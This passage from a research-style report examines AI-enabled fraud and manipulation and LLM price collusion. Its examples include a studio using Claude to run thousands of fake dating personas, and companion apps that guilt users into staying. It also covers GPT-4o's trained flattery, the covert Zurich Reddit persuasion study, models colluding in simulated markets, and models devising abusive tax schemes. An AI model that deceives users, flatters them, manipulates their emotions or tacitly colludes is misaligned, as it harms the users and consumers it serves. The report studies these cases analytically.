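The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI and warned that the true number could be higher, since many victims never learn how a scammer wrote a message. The count could also include cases where scammers made little or no use of AI. A victim might wrongly think AI wrote a message that a person wrote, or mention AI because the scammer had promised profits from an AI trading program.

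beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, 7.1 times the FBI's figure. The group built its estimates on the FBI's data, and its figure for all online crime is also 7.1 times the FBI's, so it probably scaled up both to allow for victims who don't report. If so, the $6.3 billion contains no new information about AI. Neither the group's figure for AI-enabled fraud nor the FBI's shows how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

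Some victims would not know they had anything to report. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. This was far more contact than in the persuasion experiments. Users paid for matches and messages with coins bought in the app. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real workers, who handled video calls so that suspicious users would believe the other profiles were real too.

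The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, so the fraud was not visible from within a conversation. In a few cases the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, including harm to users who had disclosed serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic doesn't say how much the users spent. Some may have enjoyed the conversations, but they paid under a false belief.

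### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A companion app can exploit its users' feelings even though it tells them that they are talking to an AI. An app that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions has a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

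The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of them read each reply and decided whether it used one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. They almost always agreed.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", although no real users took part in this stage. In separate data, between 11% and 23% of real conversations included a goodbye, so many users never give an app this chance to manipulate them.

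In the follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly assigned replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
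| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies caused people to stay. The largest effect, which the paper describes as a 14-fold boost, was in time an extra 82 seconds. The multiple is large because people who got a polite goodbye sent almost no further messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, which supports calling the tactics manipulative.

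The participants were paid and had used the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore its pleas to stay. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses these tactics could lose customers.

The study can't show what the companies intended. A character trained on romantic fiction might beg users to stay even if nobody designed it to. Flourish's clean record suggests that design matters, but Flourish is only one app.

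### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A clearer case of unintended manipulation occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and agreeing with whatever they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People tend to like being agreed with, so the new signal favoured flattery and weakened another signal that had limited it. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because it did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial liked it.

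Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Nobody at OpenAI intended to exploit people's liking for praise, but training rewarded the model for doing so. The company acknowledged that such a model could fuel anger or encourage impulsive decisions, but published no measurements of how often that happened. The episode is therefore good evidence of how flattery arises but weak evidence of the harm it does.

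### The University of Zurich's covert test

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view changes can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, which the researchers checked first.

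The researchers randomly used one of three versions of the AI. The first was given only the post. The second was also given the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's earlier posts. The third had been trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft, the team reported that these versions won deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

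The study drew fierce criticism when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025, after the team had told them about it. The users had not consented, though the researchers had told the model that they had given informed consent. The forum's rules also required users to disclose AI-written comments. Some accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers defended the work as important for protecting people from this kind of manipulation. But Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

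Even apart from the ethics, the comparison with humans is weak evidence. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so their success rate doesn't measure what equally diligent people would have achieved. An invented rape survivor may win a delta because readers trust the experience, and a human liar could exploit that trust too. Deltas are also awarded publicly, on a forum for people who want their views challenged, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Without a published paper and data, outsiders can't examine any of this properly.

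The comparison between the AI versions is sounder because the researchers assigned them at random. The version with personal data received deltas on about 18% of posts, and the version without it on about 17%. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personal data adds little to persuasion.

### How the field evidence compares with the experiments

In the field, as in the experiments, attention limits persuasion. AI makes comments and articles easy to produce, but most people ignore them. Long conversations, where AI was most persuasive in the experiments, happen mainly where people came to talk, such as dating and companion apps. The field evidence and the experiments also both suggest that guilt is a relatively weak tactic. In Google DeepMind's study, appeals to guilt were associated with less change of mind, and the companion that claimed to need the user kept people engaged for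 the shortest time of the five manipulative versions.

The laboratory and field evidence differ most in the size of the effects. A single laboratory conversation moved opinions by several points, while nobody has shown that any of these influence campaigns moved opinion at all. But hardly anyone has been able to measure the campaigns' effects. Suppose that reading one of the Iranian articles shifted people's views by one point on a 100-point scale. If opinions typically vary by about 25 points from the average, a survey would need roughly 10,000 readers and 10,000 otherwise similar non-readers to have a good chance of detecting the shift. Finding similar non-readers would be hard too, because people who choose to read about the Middle East already differ from those who don't. The campaigns may therefore have had small effects that nobody has detected.

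The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable, not typical misuse. Companies gain from showing that they caught an operation early, and they can't report operations they missed or those whose operators ran open-weight models on their own computers. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught, so more careful operators may be missing from the record. It is somewhat reassuring that two competitors both report low engagement and that reporters could find the planted Iranian articles themselves.

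Companies that run companion apps could produce much better evidence, because they can randomly vary the apps' replies and follow the same users for months. They would need to measure more than whether users like the replies, since users' approval misled OpenAI about its flattering model.

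## Simulated markets and tests of economic skill

Economists also study pricing programs in simulations, partly because market records seldom show what sellers intended or what they would have charged under competition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) give two more reasons in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*: firms rarely disclose what software they use, and the behaviour of several programs learning at once is too complicated to work out from theory.

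In a simulation, researchers set the costs and the demand, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly. They can also copy the market at any moment, change one firm's price in the copy and compare the result with the original. Simulations are therefore good at showing that a mechanism is possible. They can't show how often it occurs in real markets, because researchers choose the programs, the number of sellers and how long the market runs. Measuring that requires records of real prices, such as those for petrol and rent.

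### How collusion can sustain itself

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a high price and share a profit of 100 a month, or 50 each. If one cheated by charging slightly less, it would take the whole 100 for one month, but the other would then cut its price to cost, and neither would make a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the firm values later profits. The discount factor, δ, is what a profit of 1 next month is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth

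50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)

and cheating is worth 100. The firm therefore does at least as well by keeping the price high if 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means that δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 500. With δ at 0.3, it is worth only 71, so the firm cheats.

The firms can collude without an agreement, because each only has to expect the other to retaliate. With four firms sharing the profit, each gets 25 and the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.75, so collusion is harder to sustain than with two. Fast software makes collusion easier, because a firm that cheats profits only until its rival responds, and firms hardly discount profits that are a few minutes away.

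Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that depend on such a threat. A program may also charge too much because it is bad at finding the best price, in which case a competitor can profit by undercutting it.

### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues placed two pricing programs in a simulated market and had them learn by *Q-learning*, a method in which a program tries actions and scores them by the profit they bring. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period. It kept a table with 225 rows, one for every possible pair of previous prices, and a column for each price it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In every period, the program did the following:

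1. It found the row for the previous pair of prices.
2. It usually chose the price with the highest score in that row, but sometimes chose one at random. The random choices became rarer over time.
3. It observed its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It moved the score of the price it had just tried part of the way towards a new estimate, which was the profit plus δ times the best score in the new row.

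Suppose a price has a score of 5.00. The program charges it and earns 0.30, and the best score in the new row is 5.20. With δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. If the program moves the score 15% of the way to the new estimate, the score rises to 5.036.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate except through their prices. The researchers measured the outcome with an index:

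profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Monopoly profit is what each firm would earn if a single owner set both prices. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 in a perfect cartel. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a competitive profit of 0.2229 per firm in this market and a monopoly profit of 0.3375. A firm that earns 0.32 therefore has a profit gain of (0.32 − 0.2229) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 85%. Calvano and colleagues found average gains of between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

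The researchers tested whether the threat of retaliation kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For instance, the second program dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. Retaliation made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

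The results also moved in the direction that repeated-game theory predicts. When δ was only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, most of which could have come from the limited choice of prices. The gain also fell as the number of firms rose, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Objections about learning time and identical programs

At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years. den Boer and colleagues argue that collusion this slow is irrelevant to a firm's objective. With δ at 0.95, profits after the first 100 periods make up less than 1% of the total value the program is supposed to maximise. A real firm that changed prices every few minutes would have a δ much closer to 1, where Q-learning works poorly.

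They also dispute the punishment test, because non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of price cuts and recovery. *Artificial Collusion*, in the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, adds that the competitors used the same algorithm with the same settings and started at the same moment, which firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange. The first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried also outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to keep using Q-learning.

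Calvano and colleagues had anticipated some of this, noting that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train a program before using it. But training may not transfer well. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although much of the loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Later work has weakened the objection about speed. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) found that pricing programs can collude significantly faster when they use deep learning, which replaces the table with large neural networks. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) addresses the objection that the markets are too artificial, showing that Q-learners can also keep profits above the competitive level when demand rises and falls.

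The objection about identical programs is still a good reason to doubt that collusion will often arise by accident. It is a much weaker reason to doubt deliberate collusion, because firms that want to collude can agree to install the same software. Den Boer and colleagues accept that competition authorities should watch for this.

### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need the long training period because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer.

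Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, and small changes in the instructions affected how far. One version repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each version. Prices were high with both, but higher with the version that stressed profitability, which brought total profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, models with that version correctly answered, without being told, that lower prices bring more sales.

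The models' notes help explain the difference, since the models wrote more often about avoiding price wars under the instructions that stressed profitability. To test the effect on prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. Avoiding price wars can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned them. The experiment shows that a regulator could not rely on finding a suspicious instruction, because an ordinary request for profit was enough to raise prices.

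### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether the models would retaliate against a competitor that cut its price, since high prices alone don't show this. They copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Even a seller that isn't colluding lowers its price somewhat when a rival does, so they looked for a larger drop than that and checked whether the cut was still profitable.

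The table shows three of the researchers' results. For the first two rows, they trained a small open-weight model against a scripted rival, then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Sellers | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a rival that copied the model's last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that often undercut it | 1.49 times | Matched in full | No |
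| GPT-5.2, without extra training | 1.14 times, not clearly above competition | Matched in full | Unclear |

The two trained pairs charged almost the same high prices, but only the second enforced them, so an outsider could break up the first pair by undercutting it. The enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Models trained only against copies of themselves settled near the competitive price.

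Some models seemed to choose high prices because of the numbers they saw. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount by ten, which is like changing the currency, most of the open-weight models they tested with their own instructions changed how far they priced above the competitive level. A model reasoning correctly about the market would not have done this. These models sometimes wrote about price wars but did not start any.

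The results for GPT-5.2 are hard to reconcile. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings hold for it, but Tran and Yu saw cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu's tests were shorter, and prices in two sessions were still falling after 100 periods. GPT-5.2 can probably collude tacitly, but eight sessions are too few to show how reliably it does so.

### Markets of AI agents

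*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also tested what makes collusion among language models last, varying the number of sellers and how much they valued future profits. It reports prices 22% higher with two patient sellers, and 10% higher if one of the two was short-sighted. The increase was 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner prevented lasting coordination. If real markets behave similarly, collusion is most likely where two or three firms use similar models.

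Changing a firm's software may not restore competition. In a pilot with five markets, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna and the instructions that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Three markets settled into collusion, while prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level. The researchers then replaced one firm in each colluding market with a fresh copy of the model. This usually ended the collusion but raised prices, because the new copy started near a price ceiling mentioned in its instructions. The ceiling may therefore explain some of the high prices in this kind of experiment.

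Firms could also make collusion more stable without intending to, by automatically revising their models' instructions to increase profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models whose instructions were revised this way. These models set steadier prices than ordinary ones, and their collusion carried over to markets with different demand.

Models can also collude when they choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models selling several products divided the market between them. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

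Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal any of this. According to the same survey, the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. High profits are not sufficient evidence either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) gives examples of high profits that support a case for tacit collusion and others that don't necessarily support one.

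### Trading programs and two routes to collusion

Traders collude by trading less than they would if they competed. Suppose a few speculators know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110. Buying it pushes the price up, so the more they buy, the less they earn on each share. They make the most money together if they all limit their buying, but each would gain by buying more. In Tran and Yu's market with two such traders, a cartel would place orders about a quarter smaller than competitors would and earn an eighth more.

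Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market of this kind with Q-learning speculators in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The programs earned profits above the competitive level in two ways, which the researchers call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

The "artificial intelligence" route resembles punishing competitors for price cuts. If the share price moves unusually far, the programs treat this as a sign that someone has traded too aggressively and respond by trading aggressively themselves, which lowers everyone's profit. This works only when few random orders obscure what the others are doing and many investors largely ignore information about the share's value.

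The "artificial stupidity" route comes from a mistake in learning. Suppose cautious orders always earn 2, while aggressive ones earn either −4 or 10 with equal chance, an average of 3. A program that happens to lose 4 on an aggressive order may stop placing such orders and never learn that they earn more on average. An early gain of 10 does not create an equal bias towards aggressive orders, because the program keeps placing them until it meets some losses. In a noisy market, all the programs therefore drift towards caution and profit from it, even though none of them would punish a program that traded aggressively.

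In both cases other investors lose. Prices also reveal less about what shares are worth, and large orders move them more.

The second route looks easier to disrupt. Tran and Yu reproduced it and found that a trader who placed larger orders would profit. The bias disappeared when the programs also learned from what their other possible orders would have earned. Dou and colleagues doubt that traders would adopt better programs, because competitors would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But each trader could gain by upgrading first, just as a firm in a cartel can gain by cheating. Dou and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that trading systems may resemble each other because many rely on similar underlying models.

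Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behaviour that involves no agreement or intent. The objection is fair for the second route, in which the programs merely make the same mistake, but it does not change the finding that other investors bear the cost of this behaviour.

Neither study shows that trading programs learn to manipulate markets in the usual sense, which involves creating a false price or false demand. The simulated speculators in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* made money by trading less, although the paper presents the results as a risk of market manipulation through collusive trading. The simulations also have no order book in which a program could place a large order and then cancel it. Without extra training, Tran and Yu's language models were not good at colluding as traders. They earned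 no more than competitors would and did not punish aggressive trading unless instructed to. Tran and Yu also trained one small model against copies of itself, and it earned about as much as a cartel would, but it followed a fixed rule that ignored the other trader.

The wider evidence is thin too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that few studies observe AI agents trading together in a live market.

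### Abusive tax schemes

Finding a tax loophole tests harmful economic skill more directly, and also tests Schneier's prediction that AI will find flaws in rules as well as in software. A tax law specialist reconstructed 36 American tax schemes from public sources for *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*. Each took at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the authorities deliberately publish too little detail for anyone to copy the schemes.

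In the hardest test, two models from 2024 received a taxpayer's circumstances, the goal and the relevant legal texts, and had to devise a complete scheme. A specialist judged that 11 of 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 would work. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. The researchers searched for earlier descriptions and found none, but tax advisers keep their plans secret, so someone may already have used it.

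Someone had made the models' task much easier by picking out the few relevant passages from hundreds of thousands of pages of law and choosing circumstances in which a loophole was known to exist. The study also didn't compare tax lawyers working with and without a model, so it doesn't measure uplift.

Models were worse at recognising schemes that would fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether the altered version was at least legally arguable. A specialist would have rejected all 36.

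| Model | Broken schemes it called arguable |
|---|---|
| o3 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 31 of 36 |

The first three models did better when asked whether the broken schemes were *correct*, and rejected every one. But this is weak evidence of skill, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until all three models rejected the schemes.

These errors make such a model more expensive to use. At o1-preview's success rate, a specialist would have to check about three schemes to find one that works, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. But a dishonest taxpayer may not need a scheme that works, because an arguable one can be enough to avoid penalties, and the taxpayer may never be audited. Newer models may also be much better at inventing and checking schemes.

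The researchers shared all 36 schemes with the US tax authority but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to use AI to design such schemes.

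## Economic harm and economic warfare in the real world

Researchers who study real markets rather than simulated ones have to infer which sellers use pricing software and what prices competition would have produced. German petrol stations provide some of the best evidence, because since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a government database in real time.

### Petrol stations in Germany

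Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public record shows which ones adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred this from the stations' behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the method:

1. Measure how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil-price shocks and local weather.
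2. For each of the four measures, find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply.
3. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from the rest. For example, an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from headquarters, which would encourage adoption whatever the local manager was like. This method works only if headquarters did not change its stations' pricing in some other way at the same time.

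Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations without local competitors saw no increase. If the increase had come only from better demand prediction, those stations should have seen it too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021 draft) found that margins in two-station markets did not change if one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did. This implies a starting margin of about 8.4 cents a litre and adds €1.60 to the profit on a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

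One would expect this if the programs had learned that undercutting doesn't pay. A year is much shorter than the eight years that Calvano and colleagues' simulated programs might have needed, but commercial software starts with historical data.

Nobody observed which stations adopted the pricing software, and this is the study's weakest point. The draft used three measures of adoption instead of four, classed 30% of stations as adopters and found an average rise in margins of only 9%, so the adoption rate and the average rise depend on how adoption is defined. The estimate for markets where every station adopted barely changed between versions, which makes it more trustworthy. The researchers also could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. The supplier may have coordinated prices if they did; otherwise, the programs probably learned to coordinate separately.

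### RealPage and American rents

The supplier's role is much clearer in the American rental market. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The department alleged that built-in rules overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings.

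Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with pricing software cut rents more in downturns and raised them more in recoveries, as a well-informed competitor would. The economists then estimated how renters respond to prices and tested whether the landlords were setting rents more like competitors or like a single owner. Among users of the same software, the single-owner model fitted better. Coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month across 4.2 million homes.

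The size of this effect is uncertain. In slides, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) put it at $53 a month and warn that the result is not forensic evidence of collusion. They found no sign of coordination between users of different programs, which supports the idea that sharing a supplier mattered. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimates, as reported in NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, were $70 a month per affected home and more than $3.8 billion in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim's two figures would mean about $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion a year.

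High rents might also come from shared information without collusion. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings are full may raise the rent even while competing hard. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that economic theory allows for this, and they try to separate the two effects.

The courts have not settled the question either. A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and not from active leases. WSOC-TV reports that the company did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina was continuing its own case.

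Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 between renters and the companies they had sued. The companies deny all wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Even Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate implies that coordination cost renters several times the settlement total in a single year. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that five attorneys general can still seek fines and injunctions.

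RealPage's models made the alleged scheme easier to run, but the scheme relied mainly on pooled private data and a common supplier. The settlement removes most of the pooled data. It would do little about programs that learn from public prices to avoid price cuts, as the German programs seem to have done.

### A fake explosion and a real bank run

A false report can move a market within minutes. On 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show smoke rising near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by a paid "verified" account posing as Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes, once local firefighters said there had been no explosion.

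The image was probably AI-generated, but AI was not essential to the damage. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false sentence about explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% before recovering, roughly three times the drop that followed the image, because traders trusted the source. An image generator makes a hoax easier to produce, but it doesn't give the hoaxer access to a trusted account.

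Silicon Valley Bank suffered lasting damage because its weakness was real. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and requested another $100 billion for the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson et al., 2023) found that banks discussed more on Twitter beforehand lost more of their stock-market value during the run, even after accounting for their losses and uninsured deposits. This is good evidence that social media spread or amplified the panic, but share prices don't show who withdrew money. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payments data to identify runs on 22 banks. A small number of large depositors drove these runs, and the banks' weak finances contributed. A manipulator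 would therefore have been more effective by reaching a few company treasurers than by reaching millions of small savers.

AI had no known role in the run, but someone might use it to start another. In 2025, the British firms Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper tested a version of this idea by showing AI-generated rumours to 500 UK bank customers. About 60% said they would be at least somewhat likely to move their money. Fewer would probably do so in practice, since deposit insurance covers most small savers in full.

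### Bitcoin after the encryption warnings

Bitcoin had a much larger shock in December 2026. Bitcoin holders authorise payments with digital signatures based on an elliptic curve, so anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could steal coins. The US agencies' warning of 2 December did not name the affected systems, so holders had to guess whether Bitcoin was among them.

The prices below come from Grigera Naón's *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* (2026); Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* and *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (both 2026); Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026); and Hürriyet Daily News' *Bitcoin rebounds after selloff over encryption fears*.

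| Date | Price of one bitcoin | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Nearly $61,000 | Anthropic had just calmed an earlier rumour about its research |
| 3 December | Low of $50,926 | The day after the agencies' warning |
| 4 December | About $47,500 to under $42,000 in half an hour | A false rumour about OpenAI had spread that afternoon |
| 5 December | Low of $40,907 | OpenAI and Anthropic said there was no immediate threat to the public |
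| 7 December | About $47,000 | Partial recovery |

The price of bitcoin fell by a third in four days and had regained about 30% of that loss two days later. Roughly 20 million bitcoins exist, so the fall cut their total value by about $400 billion.

The warning was probably the main trigger. James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security. But Bitcoin was already falling before the warning. Its low was about half its 4 November price, and roughly half of that dollar loss came before the warning. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that investors were also following interest-rate expectations, and Hürriyet Daily News reports withdrawals from investment funds.

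The false rumour came from the investor Martin Shkreli, who posted that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. If that were true, ordinary computers could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Shares in three quantum-computing companies each fell more than 10% after the post, which is probably the clearest sign of its effect. Two senior OpenAI researchers denied the claim, but Bitcoin kept falling.

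Borrowed money made the fall steeper. Suppose an investor puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall wipes out the investor's $10, so the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin, which pushes the price down and triggers further sales. 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) reports that exchanges closed $4.48 billion of such positions in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion of bets on a rising price. According to Crypto With Block, net selling of futures (contracts to trade later at a set price) totalled $8.3 billion from the morning of 3 December, compared with $349 million in the market for bitcoin itself.

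AI research helped cause this shock by leading to the warning, but nobody has shown that AI attacked Bitcoin. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) notes that no public evidence showed the findings could be used to work out the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. Doubt caused the damage, as it did when people in neutral Europe stopped trusting British banknotes during Operation Bernhard.

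A new method that worked on elliptic curves in general would weaken both P-256 and the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. Cameron Winklevoss, who co-founded the exchange Gemini, therefore offered limited reassurance when he pointed out that Bitcoin does not use P-256. Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. Those bitcoins were worth about $82 billion at the low of 5 December. Replacing Bitcoin's signatures requires agreement among people with no central authority, and Inquisitr reports that the network's last upgrade took three years.

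### How similar models could deepen a crisis

Financial authorities worry that many firms that rely on similar AI models could react to a shock in the same way. Suppose 100 funds hold the same bond, and on a bad day each has a 10% chance of selling it. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in ten million. If all 100 follow the same model, the average is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that they all sell at once. The price then collapses, and models designed to sell when prices fall may trigger another round of selling.

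This can happen without any individual fund being reckless, and testing each model separately wouldn't reveal the problem. The Bank of England described this risk in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, concentrated on the related danger of many firms depending on the same few suppliers. It found that regulators were still at an early stage of measuring this dependence.

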